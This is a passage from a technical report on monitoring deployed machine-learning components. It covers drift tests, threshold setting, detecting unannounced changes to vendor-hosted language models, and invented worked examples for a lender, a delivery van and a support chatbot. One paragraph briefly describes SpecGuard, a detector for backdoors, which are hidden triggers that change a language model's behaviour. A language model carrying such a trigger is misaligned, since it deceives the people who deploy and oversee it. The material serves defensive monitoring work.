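Setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase and required no new labels. Shire and Kim also tested ways to check whether a threshold needs resetting. An estimate based on the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' new scores caught 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the others. A KS test on the same scores caught more of the damaged cases but cleared only 54% of the undamaged ones, because it also reacts to score changes that barely affect the share above the threshold.

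Restoring the false-alarm rate does not guarantee that the probe catches as many harmful prompts as before. Checking this requires labeled harmful prompts, but old ones can be reused.

The two studies reach different conclusions about realignment, a repair that uses unlabeled inputs to learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan found that it repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, with no need to adjust the scores, but measured success by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. When Shire and Kim kept the old threshold, one version of realignment left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tried, and another did so in about half. A team that realigns a probe should therefore still reset its threshold.

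Shire and Kim cite a study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Further training mostly shifted all the probes' scores by a similar amount, which preserved their ranking but left the probabilities miscalibrated. The study also showed that no correction based only on unlabeled scores can restore calibration after every possible update.

Most of these probes are meant to detect harmful or sensitive prompts rather than wrong answers, and Duan's models are small, so the percentages may not carry over to the van's detector. The mechanism still applies, because the detector's box-abstraction or Mahalanobis monitor also compares new activations with stored ones.

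### Fixed, rolling and paired references

Even if a test still works after an update, someone must decide which reference data it should use. Suppose the average debt of the lender's applicants rises by 0.2 standard deviations before each of four updates. If debt is normally distributed with a constant standard deviation and the bins are narrow, PSI is roughly the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations.

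| Update | PSI if the lender resets the reference each time | PSI against the original reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

(With the usual ten bins, the last figure is about 0.60.) If the lender resets the reference, PSI stays well below the usual limit of 0.10. Measured against the original reference, it passes 0.10 at the second update and 0.25 at the third.

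Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. If the lender trained the current version on recent applicants, 0.04 measures how far today's applicants differ from that training data. 0.64 measures how much the business has changed since the lender first tested the predictor, and so how much of the evidence from those tests still applies. If the update changed only the decision threshold, the lender has no reason to reset the reference.

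A rolling reference, such as the previous month, is good at catching sudden breaks like a corrupted column but misses slow drift. With an update every three months, debt rises by about 0.07 standard deviations a month, which adds only 0.004 to the monthly PSI. Error-based detectors also miss slow drift if they restart with every release. Four releases that each add half a percentage point to the error rate may never trigger an alarm, although the rate has risen by two points.

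A fixed reference catches slow drift, but it may eventually raise an alarm every month. The lender can keep both kinds and use the fixed one for a yearly review.

Neither kind can separate a change in the data from a change in the component. To do that, the lender needs a paired reference, obtained by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. Suppose the old version gave last year's applicants an average default risk of 5.0%, and the new version gives this month's applicants 7.0%. If the old version gives this month's applicants 6.2%, then 1.2 points of the rise come from the applicants and 0.8 from the update.

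Pairing also makes a small sample more informative. Suppose the delivery company runs two versions of its detector on the same 1,000 labeled images. The new version gets 30 images wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 10 of the old one's mistakes. Accuracy has fallen by two points, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, with an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the same fall could easily be chance.

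For language-model systems, *RADE* (2026) proposes a paired measure that needs no labels:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here g is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A team estimates D on a fixed set of requests and inspects the ones whose outcome changed. A high D isn't necessarily bad, since the new outcomes may be better. D doesn't count a change from "30 days" to "14 days", because both are answers, so the team has to check correctness separately.

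### Why constant retraining can hide concept shift

DDM and ADWIN track the errors of whichever version of the component is running. If a team retrains the component often, each version learns the latest relation between inputs and outcomes, so the error rate may barely rise even though that relation is changing quickly.

Suppose the shopping site learns within a month which customers have left, and a gradual concept shift adds one percentage point a month to the error rate of any model that isn't updated. A frozen model that starts with 10% errors reaches 22% after a year. If the site retrains the model every month and this fully restores its accuracy, the model is never more than about a month out of date and its error rate stays near 11%. The detector then has only one small increase to find, because the error rate levels off afterward. More generally, if the shift adds r points a month,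 the extra error is about r times the age of the training data in months, and regular retraining keeps that age roughly constant.

This is not a problem if the site's operators need only current accuracy. But they lose a warning that customers are behaving differently, which may matter for pricing or marketing. And if the shift speeds up, errors can rise faster than retraining can correct them.

The usual solution is to keep a frozen copy of the model, run it on the same inputs without acting on its predictions, and count its errors too. The frozen copy never changes, so a rise in its error rate must come from the data. That rise could reflect a harder mix of customers rather than concept shift, which the site can check by reweighting old labeled cases to match the new mix. The gap between the two models' error rates shows how much retraining has reduced errors.

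Keeping a frozen copy does not make labels arrive sooner. The lender's newest outcomes are a year old, so even with constant retraining, its predictor is at least a year out of date.

### Detecting changes in a vendor's model

The online shop can't keep a frozen copy of its model and may not know when the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine vendors. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only five document names that keep customers on one fixed version. Only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

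A fixed model name doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same, because the filters and routing around the model can change. None of the nine vendors gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one used in the vendor's published safety tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic checks that block an update until it meets the customer's standards. These checks work only if the vendor lets the customer choose when to switch.

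The best-known early evidence of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version mostly skipped the reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March version got only 60% right without that instruction, so much of the drop came from a change in how the model followed instructions. The June version also labeled almost every number composite. Half of the test numbers were prime, so its accuracy was close to 50%, but it would have been nearly perfect on composite numbers alone.

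A customer who doesn't know which version of a model a service is running can check for changes with Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The customer sends a fixed set of about 25 prompts, collects around ten answers to each and compares them with earlier answers from the same service. The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized versions and watermarked ones, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern. It did much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

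In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven services gave detectably different answers, and each audit cost less than a dollar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on companies that resell access to other vendors' models. It warns that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the right model, since the test covers only the prompts it uses.

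*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a vendor's model matches a local copy, using only one answer per prompt from the vendor. The customer generates many answers to the same prompt with the local copy, scores them all and finds where the vendor's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. The prompts can look like ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a dishonest vendor to recognize the test. But the method requires the model's weights, so the customer can't use it on a closed model.

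An hourly check needs a cheaper method. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the letter "x" ten times, request a one-token reply each time and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so a permutation test compares their averages with earlier ones. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, returned them.

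For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. With randomness set to zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. At a tie, tiny numerical differences make it alternate between the two, and even a small change to the weights can break the tie. The method has three steps:

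1. Send many very short prompts three times each and keep five that get different replies.
2. Sample each of the five 50 times to record the normal mix of first tokens.
3. At each later check, sample each prompt three times and compare the results with that mix.

One prompt would not be enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, three samples all show the same token a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. With five independent prompts, this happens for all five in only about one check in 1,000.

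The table compares the methods on deliberately small changes to open models. AUROC measures how well each test separates changed models from unchanged ones, and the cost covers a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice questions | Whether answers are correct | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Sampled text | 0.67 | $146 |
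| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | One token of text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the later study, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. In that study, a version of Model Equality Testing with randomness set to zero reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes in 189 live services over more than four months, nearly all in models with public weights. The researchers asked four vendors about the changes, but none confirmed one. The method with tied prompts found lasting changes in 8 of 53 live services over 23 days. One of these matched a public notice that the vendor Together AI had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

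The shop could use tied prompts if its vendor allows very short replies and lets customers switch off randomness. The search found such prompts on 78% of 131 services. The search can fail when a model reasons before answering and the vendor hides the reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too.

These tests are so sensitive that many alarms may not matter in practice. A hardware change can trigger an alarm without making any answer worse. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming tasks, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. The shop therefore still has to run its own test questions on the new version after an alarm.

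## Choosing and testing monitors for three example components

Choosing monitors for a component takes six steps:

1. Write the component profile.
2. Name the error that matters most and the time left to act on it.
3. Discard any method that fails one of the first four conditions: a readable signal, a link to that error, a reference from the running version, and enough data in time.
4. Test the remaining methods on the component's own errors, which settles the fifth condition.
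5. Set thresholds on one period of data and check them on a later one.
6. Keep checking a random sample of outputs for as long as the component is in use.

An accurate monitoring method can still be too slow to use. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) requires a safety monitor to warn early enough for the system or its user to prevent harm. Suppose a van is driving at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², the van needs 10 metres to stop, which leaves 15 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before it must start braking. *Vmem-φ* (2026) looks for unfamiliar or faulty sensor data, but the version that averages its scores over 3.2 seconds would be too slow here.

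The random sample in the last step must include outputs that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of 1,000 answers, and employees find that 20 of the 50 are wrong. They know that 40% of the alarms are justified, but not how many errors the monitor missed. If they also check 100 of the other 950 answers and find three errors, the monitor has probably missed about 28 errors and caught only about 41% of all errors. Naveed and colleagues recommend sampling both flagged and unflagged cases for this reason.

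### Three tests before a monitor goes live

A replay runs the monitor on old data in the order they arrived. At each date, the monitor may use only the data the operator had at the time. A replay of the lender's March 2024 applications therefore can't use repayments from 2025, even though they are now in the same database. The operator records how many known problems the monitor caught, how early it caught them and how many alarms it raised in periods with no known problems.

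Most components have few known problems to replay. If a monitor catches three out of three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, because a monitor with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time.

Injected shifts fill some of this gap. The operator alters a copy of the data and checks whether the monitor raises an alarm. For example, the lender could delete the income from some old applications. If the share of empty income fields rises from 0.5% to 5%, a PSI with two bins, "filled" and "empty", is about 0.106. The lender can also run the predictor on the altered applications to measure how much the fault changes its scores.

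To inject a concept shift, the operator changes the labels and leaves the inputs alone. The lender could take 2,000 old loans with 100 defaults and relabel 60 of the repaid loans as defaults, preferably within one group, such as self-employed borrowers. The default rate rises from 5% to 8%, but PSI and confidence-based estimates stay exactly the same. That result is predictable, but the test shows the people who will rely on the monitor which failure it misses. For methods that use labels, the same injection measures how long they take to raise an alarm.

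The third test compares the monitor with a trivial baseline. For a monitor that rejects single outputs, the baseline rejects the same number at random. For a monitor that estimates accuracy, the baseline assumes that accuracy hasn't changed since it was last measured. Suppose a component was 90% accurate when last measured, and its accuracy over the next five months is 90%, 91%, 89%, 90% and 82%. The baseline assumes 90% throughout and is off by two percentage points on average. An estimator that is off by two points every month has the same average error, but in the fifth month the baseline is off by eight. The comparison should therefore report the months with real changes separately.

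### Setting a threshold for unforeseen problems

An AUROC summarizes a monitor's ranking over all thresholds, but an operator has to choose a single threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how to choose it without knowing which threat will occur in use. They used three datasets of small images, two network designs and four monitors: MSP, the energy score, Mahalanobis and box abstraction. They tested each of the 24 combinations against nine threats, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks.

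For every combination and threat, they chose a threshold in four ways, using different labeled images:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat to come
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

They then tested each threshold on separate ordinary images and separate examples of the one threat. The monitor had to reject the network's wrong answers and accept its right ones.

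The first method, choosing the threshold with the highest F1, produced a monitor that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 runs. Imbalanced data can cause this. Suppose the tuning set contains 900 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Rejecting all 1,000 gives an F1 of 0.95. A monitor that rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones is far more useful, but its F1 is only 0.88.

One remedy they tried was to balance the tuning set before calculating F1. The other was to maximize the g-mean:

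g-mean = √(share of wrong answers rejected × share of right answers accepted)

In the example, a monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, and the useful monitor has a g-mean of 0.80. Balanced F1 generally led to stricter monitors that caught more errors, while the g-mean led to fewer needless rejections.

Knowing the threat in advance gave the best thresholds. Without that knowledge, using ordinary images alone and maximizing the g-mean worked best. Adding a mixture of other threats made the results worse, even when the mixture included the actual threat. Dang and colleagues suggest that such a mixture spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers, because some altered images look strange but are easy to classify, while some attacks look ordinary but still cause errors.

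They also tested the usual rule in this literature, which sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs. It did worse than the g-mean threshold on measures that balance missed errors against needless rejections. The 95% rule can also reject too much in continuous use. The van's detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so if 90% of its outputs are right, rejecting 5% of those means about 1,600 needless rejections an hour.

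The study's statistical tests show which approach consistently performed better, but they don't measure how many errors a better threshold would prevent. The images were also small and contained one object each. Still, the study casts doubt on published results that use the same kind of threat to choose a threshold and to test it, since operators seldom know in advance what kind of threat they will face.

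The later paper *Vmem-φ* shows how much a monitor's results can depend on its threshold. Moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile of ordinary scores reduced false alarms from 2.8% to 0.5%. The monitor still caught every case of one sensor fault, hot pixels, but its detection rate for another, signal dropout, fell from 100% to 0.8%. A test with only hot pixels would have shown fewer false alarms and no loss of detection.

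A threshold can also fail when the task or the model changes. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a language model's behavior. It separated triggered from normal requests with AUROCs of 0.965 to 1.000 on conversations, mathematics and programming, but only 0.874 on summaries. Scores for normal requests also differed between these tasks, so a threshold chosen for one could be badly wrong for another. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) finds a fixed threshold insufficient for models that adapt to incoming data during use, because adaptation can change the scale of their uncertainty scores.

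Some teams tune monitors using only good outcomes. *ReAP* (2026), which monitors sequences of actions, sets its thresholds using successful runs and lets them vary during a run. It raises an alarm if either of two scores, one for present failures and one for predicted failures, crosses its threshold. False alarms accumulate when monitors are combined this way, so the operator should set a false-alarm limit for the whole combination.

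### Training a monitor on degraded data

If a team can name the likely problems in advance, it can also train a monitor to recognize them. In one method, the team takes labeled images and adds effects such as blur and haze at several strengths. It measures the component's accuracy at every combination of strengths and sorts the combinations into safety levels, based on what the whole system can tolerate. It then trains a second model to predict the safety level from an image, so the monitor needs no labels in use.

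Researchers tried the method on a classifier for seven speed-limit signs, which was 98% accurate on 4,110 clear images. They added haze and blur to these images, each at five strengths, which gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images. The classifier's accuracy was at least 70% in 15 combinations, between 40% and 70% in seven and below 40% in three. The monitor assigned 92% of the test images to the right one of these three accuracy levels, while always choosing the top level would have been right for 60%.

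However, this test was easy. The researchers split the images into training and test sets after creating the degraded versions, so the monitor had probably trained on other versions of almost every sign in the test. Every kind of damage in the test also appeared in the training data. The monitor predicts a safety level, not whether a particular answer is right, and even at the top level, up to 30% of the classifier's answers could be wrong. The researchers call for more realistic examples.

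*CUBICS* (2026), a later paper on estimating a component's performance in different situations, points out two further limits of current monitors. Most report only whether a condition has been violated, not how likely a failure is, and it may be unclear whether a situation counts as rain or night. Both limits matter for a monitor trained on degraded images. If it assigns a 70% probability to light haze, where the detector's error rate is 5%, and 30% to dense haze, where the rate is 40%, the expected error rate is 15.5%, but reporting only "light haze" would suggest 5%.

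### The loan-default predictor

The three example components and their test results are invented. The lender's most important error is underestimating the risk of default. It makes new loans every month, so it wants a warning within months, but the final labels take a year to arrive.

| Method | Result | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| PSI on each column | Passes for changed or faulty inputs | Readable signal: it needs only the applications |
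| PAPE | Passes for a changed mix of applicants | Tested link: it works on old loans |
| Default count after three months | Passes | Enough data in time: nine months earlier than final labels |
| ADWIN on final outcomes | Fails as an early warning | Enough data in time: labels are a year late |
| Distance check on each application | Fails | Link to the error: familiar applicants can become riskier |
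| Manual audit of new loans | Fails | Enough data in time: nobody can look up future repayments |

The lender replays twelve months of old loans. In eleven of them, about 100 of 2,000 borrowers defaulted, and PAPE's recalibrated probabilities predicted that number to within 20, about as well as chance variation allows. Assuming a 5% default rate did equally well, because the mix of applicants hardly changed. The lender therefore creates a batch with twice as many self-employed borrowers, who default more often. The batch has 140 defaults. PAPE predicts 134, while the 5% assumption still gives 100, so PAPE is worth using.

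In the twelfth month, after a large local employer had closed, 160 borrowers defaulted, while PAPE predicted 105. The three-month count would have helped, since it had reached 33 instead of the usual 20.

The lender still has to choose a threshold for that count. In an ordinary month, the count reaches 28 about 5% of the time, so a threshold of 28 gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A threshold of 32 lowers this to about 9%. But if the default rate rises from 5% to 8%, and the expected count from 20 to 32, a threshold of 28 detects the change in about 80% of months and a threshold of 32 in only half. The lender chooses 28 because an alarm starts an investigation and does not stop lending.

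### The camera-based object detector

For the delivery company, the detector's worst error is missing a pedestrian in the van's path. The van has to respond to a single miss within about 1.5 seconds, and the company has to notice by the next quarterly release if the detector has become worse.

| Method | Result | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| ODD check by clock and position | Passes for driving outside tested conditions | Readable signal: it doesn't depend on the detector |
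| Brightness limits | Pass for dark or glaring images | Tested link: misses rise in such images |
| Flicker check | Passes for pedestrians who appear and disappear | Readable signal: it compares successive frames |
| Confidence or box abstraction for each box | Fails for missed pedestrians | Readable signal: there may be no box |
| Comparison with radar | Fails | Readable signal: these vans have only a camera |
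| Drift test with an independent encoder | Passes for new surroundings | Current reference: the encoder stays the same after updates |
| Audit of 400 images a month | Passes for a lasting rise in misses | Enough data in time: results arrive before the next release |

The drift test and the audit can't protect the pedestrian in front of the van, so the fast checks need their own tests. The company takes recorded drives and deletes the box around a pedestrian in every other frame, which should make the flicker check raise an alarm. When the company deletes the box in every frame, the check has nothing to compare and raises no alarm.

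Brightness limits need a different baseline, a rule that warns after sunset. That rule is trivial to implement, so the brightness monitor is useful only if it also catches errors the rule misses, such as those in tunnels or low sun. Because low sun is a known threat, the company follows the findings of Dang and colleagues and chooses the threshold using ordinary images and images taken in low sun. It leaves out images with unrelated problems, such as random noise.

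To reduce false alarms, the company requires five suspicious frames in a row, which takes 0.5 of the 1.5 seconds available. Glare often lasts for many frames, so the company needs recorded drives to measure how many false alarms remain. It accepts one needless slowdown per ten hours of driving and finds a threshold that causes ten in 100 hours of summer driving. The same threshold causes 40 in 100 hours of winter driving. This is too many to be chance, so the company has to choose the threshold again with data from both seasons.

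The company can then use safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost to judge whether the combination is worth using, provided that it measures them for whole trips as well as single images.

### The vendor-hosted support model

The shop's worst error is a false statement about a customer's right to a refund. The shop can hold an answer for several seconds before sending it, or longer if an employee has to check it. It also needs to know within weeks whether the vendor's model has gotten worse.

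| Method | Result | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and activation probes | Fail | Readable signal: the vendor returns only text |
| Sample agreement | Passes for answers that vary | Tested link: works on the shop's refund questions |
| Stated confidence | Fails | Link to the error: it is high for nearly all wrong answers |
| Judge model with the current policy | Passes for answers that contradict the policy | Current reference: the shop measures the judge's errors for each version |
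| Thumbs-down clicks | Fail as an estimate of errors | Link to the error: most deceived customers don't click |
| Tied prompts | Pass for unannounced model changes | Readable signal: this vendor lets customers switch off randomness |
| Random audit of 40 answers a week | Passes for a large, lasting rise in errors | Enough data in time: a rise from 5% to 10% takes about four weeks |

The shop writes 500 refund questions with known answers, and the model gets 42 wrong. For 400 questions, all ten further samples agree with the model's answer, and 12 of those answers are wrong. Of the other 100 answers, 30 are wrong. Reviewing those 100 catches 71% of the errors, while reviewing 100 at random would catch about 20%. Stated confidence is much worse at identifying errors. It is at least 9 out of 10 for 480 answers, including 38 of the 42 wrong ones.

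Costs can set the threshold. If a review costs €2 and a wrong answer about a refund costs €40, a review pays off when the chance of an error is above 2/40, or 5%. The error rate is 3% with full agreement and 30% otherwise, so employees should review every answer without full agreement. With 300 refund answers a day, this means about 60 reviews, which take two hours at two minutes each.

The judge then checks the 400 answers with full agreement. It rejects 9 of the 12 wrong answers and 19 of the right ones, so employees review 28 more answers and three errors remain. These rates apply only to the current model and to questions written by the shop's staff. The weekly audit shows whether real customers' questions produce more errors.

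### What the chosen combinations still miss

| Component | Combination that remains | Failure that it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loan-default predictor | PSI, PAPE and the three-month default count, with final outcomes as a later check | A concept shift in its first three months, or one that affects only later defaults |
| Object detector | ODD check, brightness limits, flicker check, drift test and monthly audit | A pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame of a clear image |
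| Support model | Sample agreement, judge model, tied prompts and weekly audit | An outdated refund rule in the shop's instructions, the judge's policy and the employees' guide |

Closing these gaps requires information that is not in the monitors' data, so more tuning would not help. The lender could track local job losses, the delivery company could add radar, and the shop could have whoever changes the refund policy confirm that every copy has been updated. The lender also cannot learn which refused applicants would have repaid unless it gives loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

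### What is known about monitoring in practice

There is little evidence on how well such combinations work in real use. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 of the 94 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of those, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on datasets or in controlled settings, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

The review looked for methods that practitioners had developed or used, and 39 of its 94 sources are tool websites. Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 come from outside academic publishing, so the lack of evaluations doesn't mean that most research on monitoring is untested. But it shows how little a buyer can learn from product descriptions. One vendor claims that its tool has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, but that number doesn't show how many errors the tool caught.

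The gaps affect all three example components. Only two of the 94 sources cover monitoring for concept shift, the main problem that the lender's monitoring misses. Only one covers models that run on local devices, as the van's detector does. Fifty sources deal with generative AI, but 33 are tool websites.

The report by Rao and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST describes what guidance is missing. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. They were unsure what to measure, how to set baselines and thresholds, what to do after an alarm and whether anyone had independently assessed the commercial tools. The report collects these problems but does not recommend particular monitors, and its quotations can't show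 how common each problem is.

### One standard set or a separate choice for each component

An organization with many components has good reasons to want one standard set of monitors. It can then pay for the software once, train its staff once and compare all its components on one screen. Participants in the NIST workshops complained about the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring experts. One said that calculating metrics differently for each use made it hard to build a shared platform. Naveed and colleagues found organizational and skill gaps reported in 30 sources, more than any other problem except tracing a fault to its cause. Custom monitors also need maintenance, and a badly maintained one may be worse than a simple standard one.

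However, the comparison on one screen can be misleading, because a green light can mean something different for each component. The same PSI threshold causes frequent false alarms at a small branch and almost none at a large one. PSI on pixels would give the delivery company almost no information about missed pedestrians. If the standard set includes a confidence score for every output, the shop would have to use stated confidence, which failed its test.

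The case for standardization is strongest for the work around the monitors. Every component can have a profile in the same format, a record of updates and a named person who responds to alarms, and can be tested with a replay and an injected concept shift. Every team can report audited error rates with uncertainty intervals. These rates are easier to compare than drift scores, although a missed pedestrian and a wrong delivery date have very different consequences.

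The signals to monitor should depend on the kind of component. A lender with 20 tabular predictors could reasonably use one template for all of them, with separate reference data and thresholds for each. Naveed and colleagues propose software that would suggest a first configuration from a structured description of the system. People who know the application would then check that configuration. The component would still need tests on its own errors, but the software could save much of the work of setting them up.

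A small organization with one engineer may not be able to follow the whole procedure for every component. It could begin with checks for missing or malformed inputs and a random audit wherever people can determine the right answer. Both are easy to explain and maintain. It can then spend its remaining time on the component whose errors would do the most harm.
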